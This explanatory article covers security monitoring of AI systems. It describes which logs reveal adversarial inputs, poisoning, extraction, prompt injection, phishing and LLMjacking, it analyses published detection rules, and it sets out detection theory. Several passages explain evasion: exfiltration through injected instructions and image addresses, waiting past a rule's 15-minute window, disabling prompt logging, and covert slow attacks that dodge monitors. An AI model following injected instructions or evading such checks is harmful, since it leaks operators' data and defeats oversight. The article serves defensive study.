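# Security monitoring of AI systems: how adversarial inputs, phishing, data theft and brute-force attacks show up in logs

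## What is attacked and what the operator's logs record

Security monitoring of an AI system means collecting the records the system produces while it runs and searching them for signs of an attack. These records, which engineers call telemetry, include logins, requests, model inputs and outputs, tool calls, network traffic and bills. Some attacks exploit the way a model learns from data and responds to text. Others are the ordinary attacks on passwords, keys and stored files that every online service faces. An attacker who cannot trick the model may find it easier to steal a user's login.

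One example is a chatbot that a company runs for its staff. An employee logs in and types a question. A small classifier, the message filter, checks the question and blocks it if it looks malicious. Otherwise, the chatbot searches the company's internal documents, adds the passages it finds to the question, and sends the whole text over the internet to a large language model on a cloud provider's servers. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also generate tool calls, which the chatbot carries out to open a web page or send an email. The provider charges by the text token, the word fragment in which language models process text. Every few months the company trains the model further on past conversations.

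### What the attackers want, and how many queries they need

An adversarial input is designed to make a model err, often by slightly changing a normal input. Against the chatbot, the attacker wants a malicious message to pass the filter. An attacker who can only send messages and see which ones get through has to search by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model, building the input against it and sending only the finished input, which leaves a single query in the company's logs.

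Real attackers may not use either method. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing web page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. A monitor that looks for long runs of near-identical queries would probably have missed them.

Poisoning is planting data that a model will later train on or retrieve, to change its behaviour. For example, the attacker might want the chatbot to give a false bank account number to anyone who asks how to pay a certain supplier. The attacker can do this without sending the chatbot a query, by getting a document into the shared folder that it searches. Researchers have shown that one poisoned document can be enough. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute,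 assumes that operators regularly retrain models on data from daily use, as the company in the example does. An attacker can then poison the model by talking to it. Users did this to Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, in less than 24 hours.

Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries, and it depends on query volume more than any other attack on the model. Here the attacker wants a low-cost imitation of the company's retrained model, usually made by distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, so distillation alone is not evidence of theft. A perfect copy is impossible, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but the attacker only needs a model that performs about as well, and can also use it as the substitute on which to prepare adversarial inputs.

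In a prompt injection attack, a language model reads instructions hidden in text and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. This is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as one stretch of text. An employee can type such instructions directly to override the rules that the company has set for the chatbot. In the indirect form, an outsider puts the instructions in a web page, an email or a document. This form is more troubling for whoever reads the logs because the attacker sends no query, and an innocent employee with a valid login sets off the attack by asking an ordinary question.

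Indirect injection and poisoning overlap, because a planted document can contain false facts, commands or both. The American taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and so lists some of them several times, which is partly why Kiribuchi and colleagues sort them by technique instead, into eleven types.

Exfiltration, moving data out of a system without authority, is often the purpose of the other attacks. A single query from the victim is enough for an injected instruction to make the model open the attacker's web address with confidential text appended, or display an image whose address contains that text. Someone with a stolen login can ask the chatbot for documents, over as many queries as needed, or copy the document store without using the model.

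Phishing is tricking a person into giving up a password or approving a login, usually with a fake message or login page. A brute-force attack tries many passwords or keys to find one that works. Examples are password spraying, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts, and credential stuffing, which tries username and password pairs leaked from another site. Neither phishing nor brute force requires querying the model, though brute force requires many login attempts. Activity after a successful attack can be very visible. In LLMjacking, criminals use stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense, sending as many queries as the account allows.

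Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around the model to the older cybersecurity taxonomies. An operator cannot separate these from attacks on the model so neatly, because one stolen key can lead to extraction, exfiltration and LLMjacking.

### Login and gateway

An employee's request first goes through the login service, of which Microsoft's Entra is a typical example. Entra's sign-in records identify the user, the organisation and the resource, and give the time, the result and, for a failure, an error code. Microsoft also lists fields for a risk rating. Individual entries show the IP address, location, browser, operating system and the sequence of authentication methods the user went through. These records are the natural place to look for brute-force attacks, which produce many failed logins. Phishing is harder to see because a phished password produces a successful login,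 and only the location, device or authentication method may look wrong.

Some error codes record harmless events. The sample entry that Microsoft publishes has the code 50140, which means that the "Keep me signed in" prompt interrupted the sign-in. A rule that treated every code other than success as a wrong password would count this event as an attack. Some fields also depend on the company's licence. Without the right one, a risk field contains only the word "hidden".

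The API gateway is the server that checks keys, limits the rate of requests and passes them on. Its log usually holds the account or key, the IP address, the time, the address requested, the size of the request and a status code, such as the code for a refused key or for too many requests. The cloud provider keeps a similar record. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives a sample entry for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for hosting models. The entry contains the account number, the access key identifier, the user name, the IP address, the calling software, the time, the region, the model and a request number, but no prompt text.

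The provider's log also doesn't identify which person at the example company sent a question, because the chatbot's server makes every call to the model. The log shows the same key and IP address whether the question came from the finance director or from a thief using the finance director's password. To trace a suspicious model call to a person, the company must attach its own labels to requests or match them by time with its own logs. Microsoft warns that even when the same correlation ID appears in several logs, an analyst may not be able to join those logs across services.

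When a model streams its answer, AWS writes one log entry for the call and another at the end with the text-token counts. The two entries look alike in almost every field, so an analyst who counts both counts each streamed call twice.

### Model inputs, retrieval and tools

The AI layer matters most for attacks on the model, but its default logs are the least detailed. In *AI Security Monitoring*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Desseaux says that most security teams watch network traffic and system logs, while few watch the AI layer. This is a practitioner's impression, but the default settings of common software would produce this result.

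Amazon Bedrock does not log prompts and responses unless the customer turns logging on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the contents of each record as the time, account, region, caller, model, full request and response, and the number of text tokens in each. Texts over 100 kilobytes go to separate storage, and calls through some other Bedrock endpoints do not produce these records even with logging on.

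OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the format of telemetry, also makes recording messages optional. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software records the model's name, the text-token counts, the reason the model stopped and any error type, but it records messages only if the operator opts in. The stated reasons are that messages are sensitive and often large, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and not everyone who needs operational data should read users' conversations.

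The remaining records describe the traffic without showing its content. Text-token counts can reveal a caller who suddenly sends fifty times the usual volume, but not a two-sentence injection inside a long document.

Records of retrieval and tool use have the same gap, and it is more serious there. By default, OpenTelemetry records the name of the tool and an identifier for the call. The arguments, the result, the search text and the list of retrieved documents are optional. The example company's log might therefore show that the chatbot sent an email at 14:02, but not the recipient, the text or which document had just entered the prompt. On Bedrock, calls to the document search and to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) do not appear in the activity log unless the customer turns on logging for them, and AWS charges extra for this. The same goes for separate records of the filter's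 decisions, which can show that the filter blocked a message for violent content even when the log doesn't include the message.

By contrast, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American and other government agencies, tells operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory and decisions, according to the trade site TechInformed.

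### Outgoing traffic and billing

When a tool opens a web page, the request leaves through the company's network, where firewalls and proxies typically record the time, the machine, the destination, the number of bytes and whether the connection succeeded. Encryption hides the content, but the destination alone can reveal an exfiltration that the tool log did not record. An attacker can avoid these network logs by putting the stolen text in the address of an image. The employee's browser then fetches the image, so the request comes from a laptop that may be at home, off the company's network.

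The last record is the bill, which lists the text tokens used and the money owed by account, model and day. It arrives late and doesn't include content, but the provider always keeps it because it needs the record to charge customers. If invocation logging is on, the operator doesn't have to wait for the bill, because AWS supplies a ready-made query that adds up text tokens for each caller and lists the heaviest users first.

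| Attack | Where it can leave traces | What default settings tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Gateway, filter decisions, model input | The text of the message |
| Poisoning | Change history of the document store, retrieval | Which documents the chatbot retrieved |
| Model extraction | Gateway, text-token counts, billing | The prompts, which would show a systematic sweep |
| Prompt injection | Retrieval, tool calls, outgoing traffic | The retrieved text and the tool's arguments |
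| Phishing | Login | Risk details, without the right licence |
| Brute-force attack | Login, gateway | Little |
| Exfiltration | Tool calls, outgoing traffic | The data that left |
| LLMjacking | Provider's call log, billing | What the thieves used the model for |

### The cost of logging prompts

Recording everything would close most of these gaps, but it would also create a second copy of internal documents that the original access permissions don't protect. This is because each prompt in the example system contains passages from those documents along with the employee's question. A full prompt log would also contain anything employees paste into the chat, including passwords.

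Such logs have leaked from 302.ai, a middleman that gives customers access to many companies' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an open storage folder containing more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, replies and timestamps. Some included home addresses and birth dates, and some came from another company's customer-support chatbot, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, researchers found the folder in early August 2026 and it stayed open for about another month. The article notes that criminals could use such conversations to write convincing phishing messages, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

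Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports a larger case, in which a researcher accessed roughly 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI through a mistake in its database settings. The company behind the app, not the developers of the models, had stored the conversations. Firms the operator never chose can also collect prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes a test by the security firm Dragos in which resellers of model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

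The failures at 302.ai and Chat & Ask AI were storage failures, so they do not make content logging a bad idea. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the texts in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the general log. An investigator can then fetch the text of one suspicious request, while the staff who watch for slow responses see only times and counts.

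### Indicators, alarms and how to score them

An indicator is a pattern in a log that is evidence of an attack but not proof. Forty failed logins in a minute are an indicator of brute force, and a login from a country where the company has no staff is an indicator of phishing. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a script with an expired password or an employee on holiday. An alarm is the message that a monitoring system sends to a person or another program when an indicator crosses a limit the operator has set.

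The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. If the company's own testers stage 50 attacks and 40 set off alarms, the detection rate is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, so 20 alarms in 10,000 ordinary requests make a rate of 0.2%. Even at that rate, most alarms may be false, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Operators can usually raise the detection rate by making alarms easier to trigger, but this also causes more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

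Time to detection, called dwell time in incident statistics, is the time from the start of an attack to the moment the operator notices it. If an alarm goes off on Friday night but nobody reads it until Monday, the time to detection is more than two days.

The detection rate is much easier to measure in a laboratory than in a running business, because testers know how many attacks they launched. A company monitoring live traffic knows only about the attacks that it found or that others reported, so its calculation leaves out any others.

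## Indicators in official guidance and published detection rules

Official guidance on indicators comes from standards bodies and government agencies. It mostly tells operators what to log and leaves them to decide what looks suspicious. Security companies write most of the published detection rules, which are short programs that search a log for an exact pattern and raise an alarm on finding it. Both sources are good evidence of what experts think attacks look like, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks an operator would catch, because test results are seldom published.

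### What official guidance tells operators to log

The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. In the July 2026 version's entry on telemetry logging, MITRE advises operators to record the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also advises recording intermediate steps, data accessed, tool calls, installation commands and each agent's identity. Following this advice on Bedrock requires changing the default settings. MITRE adds that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden, but cites no evidence.

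The entry on adversarial inputs covers predictive models, such as the classifier that filters messages at the example company, not the chatbot behind it. MITRE advises checking each input before the model processes it, using statistical tests, a second model or consistency checks. It also advises watching for series of queries that look like a search for an input that works. The entry doesn't rank these methods or give an alarm threshold. For language models, MITRE recommends guardrails, which filter prompts, retrieved documents, answers and tool calls, and asks operators to log the guardrails' decisions.

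To counter model extraction, MITRE recommends limiting queries per user, key or device, and watching for people who get around the limits by switching accounts or using stolen credentials. It concedes that limits may not stop an attack that needs few queries or that the attacker prepares offline. A US advisory of September 2026 deals specifically with distillation. To counter poisoning, MITRE recommends watching for drift, a change over time in the data or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Drift is a weak indicator because employees' questions also change whenever the company launches a product.

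MITRE grades each attack technique as feasible, demonstrated or already in criminal use. Publishing poisoned models, for example, has the highest grade. MITRE does not grade countermeasures this way, so readers can't tell from the grades whether drift monitoring would reveal such an attack.

AWS's threat catalogue is closer to field evidence, because AWS adds techniques as its incident responders observe them in real security events, though it covers only attacks that somebody noticed. *Resource Hijacking*, its entry on stolen access to Bedrock, lists the events that a thief's model calls leave in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. CloudTrail marks these calls as read-only because they change nothing in the account, so an analyst who filters the log for changes will miss them. A request to raise the account's quota is another indicator, since some thieves want more calls per minute than the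 account allows. According to AWS, thieves who get into an account with no AI application of its own don't usually turn on prompt logging, so the victim cannot read their prompts afterwards.

AWS has also used data from these cases to improve GuardDuty, its service for detecting unusual behaviour in customers' accounts. However, most of the catalogue concerns ordinary cloud security. In the March 2026 update, AWS asked customers whether they would notice abuse of login renewals, deleted machine images or changes to the outside accounts they trust.

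*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies, breaches and signs of poisoning. It requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits, and recommends that they log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives.

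ETSI expects that if developers discover poisoned data, they will do so after training. ETSI therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording the web address and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether that page is in the training set.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's European standard on AI cyber security. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

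The American equivalent, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is a preliminary draft, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* says the agency is still reviewing them and now uses that name for the project, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The draft describes adversarial inputs as a new class of vulnerability that organisations need to track, and modified data as a possible sign of poisoning. It also advises organisations that use AI for defence to log changes to the model, its training data and its settings, advice that would cover the example company's message filter.

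### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot that only answers staff questions about internal documents probably isn't high-risk. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", as quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026), the logs must cover risks and modifications to the system, monitoring after sale, and daily operation, and companies must keep them for at least six months.

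The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Once it applies, Article 12 will ensure that investigators have records to read, but it will not specify which patterns in those records should trigger an alert.

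### One indicator for each attack

The table lists one main indicator or pair of indicators for each attack, with the first thing an operator might do about it.

| Attack | Log layer | Indicator | Common innocent explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Gateway, filter decisions | Many near-identical inputs from one account | A user rewording a blocked question, or staff testing a new filter | Slow the account down and read the inputs |
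| Poisoning | Change history of documents and training data | Unexplained edits, or drift in the model's answers | A routine update, or a real change in what people ask | Set the changed data aside and restore the last good version |
| Model extraction | Gateway, text-token counts | Sustained high volume to one model | A batch job, or a busy application that uses one key | Find the key's owner and lower its quota |
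| Prompt injection | Model input, tool calls, outgoing traffic | Text that tries to override instructions, or an AI tool contacting a new domain | A security test, or a newly installed plug-in | Suspend tool calls and find the source of the text |
| Phishing | Login | A successful login from a new device and place | Travel, or a new phone | End the session and telephone the employee |
| Brute-force attack | Login, gateway | Many failures on one account, or a few on each of many | A script with an expired password | Block the source and look for a success among the failures |
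| Exfiltration | Filter decisions, model output, outgoing traffic | Repeated blocks for sensitive information, or a secret key in an answer | An employee pasting in a customer's record | Replace any exposed key and trace what left |
| LLMjacking | Provider's call log, billing | A long-term key lists the models and then runs one | A developer's first use | Confirm the owner, and disable the key if in doubt |

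The rows for prompt injection, exfiltration and LLMjacking take their indicators from published rules. Those for adversarial inputs, poisoning and extraction adapt general advice from MITRE and ETSI into signs an analyst could search for. Those for phishing and brute force reflect long-standing practice in ordinary login security.

### A rule for stolen AWS keys

Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, publishes its detection rules. Its rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) targets LLMjacking. It raises an alarm when someone uses a long-term AWS key to list the models available on Bedrock and then uses the same key to run one within 15 minutes.

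This sequence is suspicious because of how AWS grants access. A long-term key belongs to a named user, has an identifier that begins with AKIA, and works until someone disables it. Software in regular use normally takes on a role instead, and AWS issues it credentials that soon expire. Elastic says legitimate Bedrock applications almost always use roles, though it gives no figures. These applications also have little reason to list the models, since their developers have already picked one. A thief who has found a key in published code doesn't know what the key can reach and has to check.

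The rule requires two CloudTrail entries. The first must be a successful call to ListFoundationModels, the Bedrock command that lists the models, by a key whose identifier begins with AKIA. The second must be a successful call to one of the four commands that send a prompt to a model: InvokeModel, InvokeModelWithResponseStream, Converse or ConverseStream. (AWS's catalogue entry spells ConverseStream two ways, so an analyst who copies from it could get the name wrong.) The rule joins the entries on the access key identifier and ignores the IP address, so it still matches if a thief changes address between the calls.

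Elastic's software runs the rule every 10 minutes and searches the last 30 minutes of logs. The searches have to overlap because a sequence can start before one search and finish after it. Suppose a thief lists the models, waits the full 15 minutes and runs one of them just after a search has finished. At the next search the first entry is 25 minutes old, so the rule still finds it, with about five minutes to spare for entries that reach the log late. The rule can therefore raise an alert within minutes of the thief's first prompt, though a person still has to read the alert.

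Elastic names one false positive, a developer using Bedrock for the first time with a long-term key. Listing the models and then trying one produces the same two log entries as the theft, so Elastic gives analysts a set of checks to tell the cases apart. The analyst finds out who owns the key and whether that person may use Bedrock, searches code and build logs for a leaked copy, and compares the IP address and calling software with the owner's usual ones. A burst of calls after the listing points towards theft. If the key looks stolen, Elastic recommends first disabling or replacing it, then reviewing every Bedrock call made with it and checking whether it was also used to access file storage, servers or stored passwords.

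A thief who knows the rule can avoid it by waiting 16 minutes, or by guessing the name of a popular model without listing any. The rule also misses stolen temporary credentials, because their identifiers begin with different letters, and it requires both calls to succeed. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock High Number List Foundation Model Failures* catches some of these failures by alerting on repeated refusals to list the models, although badly set permissions can cause those too. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) counts refusals when a thief can list models but not run them. Confused users and overly strict policies can also cause these refusals.

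### A rule for keys that delete filters or logs

Bedrock also has its own API keys, which work for anyone who holds them. AWS created them for running models, but their standard permissions also let the holder delete filters and models or switch off prompt logging. Thieves who want to run models unseen often do this, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*.

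CloudTrail uses a field named callWithBearerToken to mark every call made with such a key. The rule matches marked calls that use any of eight commands. Six of these delete a filter, a model, a training job, reserved capacity or a model's endpoint, and the other two delete or rewrite the settings for prompt logging. The rule still works if a thief switches off prompt logging, because CloudTrail is a separate log. Unlike the rule for long-term keys, this rule also matches failed attempts, since an ordinary application has no reason to try these commands.

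Elastic lists approved maintenance scripts as a source of false positives. Another likely source is an administrator enabling prompt logging with one of these keys, because the same command turns logging on and rewrites its settings.

The analyst should first revoke the key, restore whatever was deleted with it and turn logging back on. Elastic also advises checking the user account behind the key for new long-term keys, which a thief may have created to get back in. The analyst should work out when logging was off, because the prompts from that period are lost.

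### Many rules for stolen keys, few for adversarial inputs

Both of these rules concern keys, as do many of the others. Splunk, another maker of log-search software, publishes a collection of five rules called *AWS Bedrock Security*. They detect refused model calls, repeated failures to list models, and the deletion of filters, logging settings or document collections, but none examines the prompts sent to the model.

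Elastic's collection is broader, with 24 rules related to language models in a June 2026 list on detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules. Three use a language model to sort other alarms. Eight monitor AI tools and model servers on a company's own machines, for example to detect an AI tool opening files that contain passwords. Thirteen monitor traffic to hosted models, mostly by counting blocked messages, errors or unusually large requests. One of these thirteen covers model theft, in general terms such as "atypical access patterns". None of the 24 rules is designed to detect inputs subtly altered to fool a classifier, or poisoned training data.

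Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* may be the rule that comes closest to searching for adversarial inputs. Its threshold is 500 calls, so it would miss an attacker who needs only 400 queries. Ordinary traffic from the example company's chatbot, which uses a single key, might exceed the threshold on a busy day.

Coverage of prompt injection is improving. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* (2024) counts messages that Bedrock's own filter has already blocked, so it can only detect attackers who are blocked repeatedly. Two rules that detection.fyi dates to November 2026 examine the text itself, one in users' messages and the other in the assistant's answers. A classifier scores each message for attempts to override instructions and for encoded or disguised words. A language model then reviews the high-scoring messages and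 discards likely false alarms. The rule for users' messages would miss an instruction hidden in a retrieved document if the software logged the document separately from the user's message. The language model also has to read the attacker's text, which could contain instructions aimed at it.

Other Elastic rules look for the consequences of an injection or a leak. *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* fires when an AI tool on a Mac contacts an unusual domain. *Unusual High Denied Sensitive Information Policy Blocks Detected* fires when the filter has blocked one user more than five times over sensitive information. *AWS Bedrock Model Prompt or Completion Containing Credentials* searches prompts and answers for strings formatted like AWS keys. A key in a prompt usually means that a person or program pasted it there, while a key in an answer could come from training data, a poisoned document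 or an injection. In either case, Elastic advises replacing the key immediately.

Differences in logging explain part of the imbalance. CloudTrail records each command under a fixed name, so one rule works for every AWS customer, while a rule such as Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* also needs prompt logging. Adversarial inputs are even harder to write rules for, because an altered input may look normal on its own and may be misclassified by one company's model but not another's.

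### Precise patterns without error rates

Anyone can read a published rule and work out what it will miss, as with the 16-minute wait, whereas customers cannot inspect how GuardDuty decides what is unusual. But most of these rules come without a measured detection rate or false-positive rate. Elastic gives its rule for long-term keys a risk score of 73, which appears to follow from the severity label and is not the percentage of alarms that are real attacks. The rules for deleted logs, denied models and risky tool calls also score 73, although they concern quite different behaviour, and two rules of medium severity both score 47.

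Some newer Elastic rules have a label showing how many false alarms to expect. On detection.fyi, a rule for the download program curl is labeled "Noise: Medium", while a similar rule for wget, also a download program, is labeled "Noise: Unknown".

A rule's author would struggle to give one false-positive rate that fits every organization. The Bedrock rule could fire every week at a company whose developers use long-term keys every day, but might never fire at one that uses only roles. An operator can estimate the number of false alarms by running the rule over a few months of old logs and checking each match. To estimate the detection rate, the operator needs to stage attacks, for instance by giving a test key to a colleague who hasn't read the rule.

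## What theory says monitoring can detect

Probability theory shows what fraction of a monitor's alarms will be real when attacks are rare, and how quickly, at best, any monitor can detect an attacker who imitates ordinary users.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000,000 sessions are hostile, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor raises 90 alarms on hostile sessions and 9,999 on the 999,900 harmless ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct.

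For the general case, let h be the share of sessions that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alarms that are real = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

When h is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. In the example, detecting every attack would add only ten real alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones and raise the real share to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless sessions.

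The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines this problem in computer security, using a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two daily intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the monitor caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to them. The intrusion figures were assumptions, but the conclusion would hold unless they were wrong by a very large factor.

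The same problem affects tests of monitors for language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's misbehaviour before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that only just meets both conditions has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If one case in 10,000 were bad, as in the example above, about 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

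A second signal can help a great deal. The table shows the results for the example when the operator acts only if several signals agree. Each signal has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Signals required | Hostile sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

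Requiring the second signal misses nine more attacks, and requiring the third misses another eight. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, so a harmless session that sets off one is no more likely than any other harmless session to set off the next. Logins often break this assumption. For example, an employee who travels with a new phone triggers the alarms for both an unusual place and an unusual device. If half the harmless sessions that set off the first signal also set off the second, about 5,000 false alarms remain and under 2% of alarms are real attacks.

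### Collecting evidence over time

The second signal can also be the same account's later behaviour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to wait. In his sequential test, the observer updates a score after each observation and stops as soon as the score is high or low enough to decide.

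*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses the test to catch port scanners, programs that try many addresses on a network to find servers to attack. Scanners guess addresses, so most of their connections fail. The paper assumes that harmless visitors connect successfully 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A scanner's connection is then four times as likely to fail as a harmless visitor's, so each failure multiplies the visitor's score, which starts at 1, by 4, and each success divides it by 4. For a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the alarm goes off at a score of 99. Three failures in a row give 64 and four give 256, so the monitor needs at least four attempts to detect a scanner. Because scanners sometimes succeed, it needs 5.4 on average.

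The average amount that each observation of an attack adds to the logarithm of the score is called the divergence, D. It is zero if hostile and normal traffic have exactly the same distribution, and it grows as they differ. An alarm with a false-positive rate of α requires a total of about ln(1/α), so the average wait is about:

ln(1/α) / D

At α = 1%, the required total is 4.6. If an attack adds 0.5 a week, the expected wait is about nine weeks. If the attacker imitates normal users well enough to cut this to 0.05 a week, evidence still accumulates, but the expected wait grows to about 92 weeks. In the port-scan example, a scanner whose connections succeed 40% of the time makes 11.8 attempts on average before detection, instead of 5.4. The operator can lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and only double the wait.

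Wald's test starts at a known moment, but an operator rarely knows when an attack will begin. The usual solution is CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if false alarms are on average γ periods apart, the shortest possible wait between the start of an attack and its detection is about ln(γ)/D when γ is large. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this limit to detecting when a language model starts making things up. If the operator instead limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, the wait also grows with the logarithm of the period's length, according to *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025).

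All these formulas treat D as fixed, but an attacker may be able to choose it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows γ and reduces D to about 1/γ. The wait then grows in proportion to γ rather than to the logarithm of γ. If false alarms come 100 weeks apart and D is 0.01 a week, their formula gives a wait of roughly 46 weeks. Such an attack is detectable in principle, but the wait is nearly half the time between false alarms, so a real alarm is hard to tell from a false one.

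Ramtin and colleagues also calculated how much damage an attacker does before being detected. If halving D cuts the weekly damage by less than half, the attacker does the most total damage at about this slow pace. An operator who looks only for sudden bursts would then miss the most harmful strategy.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Model extraction is hard to catch when the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts that each look ordinary. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks what a provider can learn if it sees every query but has no network or payment data to link the accounts. Its monitor must therefore search for groups of accounts whose queries are unusually alike.

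Ordinary users form such groups too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. The monitor scores the groups in each week's traffic and raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold. Khilar calls the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the permitted rate the benign-coordination barrier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the most distinctive group of ordinary users stays at or below it in 99% of weeks. In symbols, for A accounts and a score ψ, the barrier B is the smallest τ for which:

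Pr(highest ψ of any benign group ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

The monitor detects a campaign if the campaign's own score is above the barrier, B. Khilar concedes that this nearly restates what a threshold is. The definition is useful because a provider can measure B from ordinary traffic, without having seen an attack.

The base rate is also less of a problem when a monitor makes one decision a week rather than a million decisions about sessions. If one week in 50 contains a campaign, and the monitor detects 90% of those weeks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, about 65% of its alarms are real.

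Khilar states four propositions about this kind of monitoring, all standard arguments applied to a new problem.

**Matching a benign group.** Suppose a group of ordinary users appears in a share π of weeks, independently of the rest of the traffic, and the attacker's accounts send queries with exactly the same joint distribution as the group's. Any test with a false-positive rate of α then has a detection rate of at most α/π. For example, if a class of students appears in 20% of weeks and α is 1%, the limit is 5%. Even if every false alarm fell in a week with the students, the monitor would flag only one such week in 20, and it would flag weeks with the attacker at the same rate because they look the same. The limit is weak when the group is rare. If the students appeared in under 1% of weeks, the provider could flag every one of those weeks and stay within the 1% false-positive rate.

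The more benign groups there are, the higher a campaign must score to be detected. If benign groups have independent scores and an average of ν of them appear each week, the campaign must outscore all but a fraction α/ν of them. With α at 1%, it must outscore 99% of groups if one appears each week, and all but one in 5,000 if 50 do. This is only a rough guide, because Khilar's own data contradicted the model for the main score, whose threshold stayed flat as the number of accounts grew.

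The more a campaign changes the weekly scores, the sooner a monitor can detect it. If the scores have one distribution without a campaign and another with it, the average wait is Wald's ln(1/α)/D weeks, where α is the allowed chance of a false alarm and D measures how much the two distributions differ. A provider that runs a separate test each week at 1% has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Khilar therefore recommends a running score that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, although this makes detection slower. With the amount of past traffic in Khilar's tests, one week could add at most 2.24 to the logarithm of the score, so even an obvious campaign needed three weeks to reach the alarm threshold of 4.6.

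An attacker who wants many useful answers is hardest to detect when they reuse real users' queries, sending the useful ones more often than usual, rather than inventing queries that look natural.

### The square-root law

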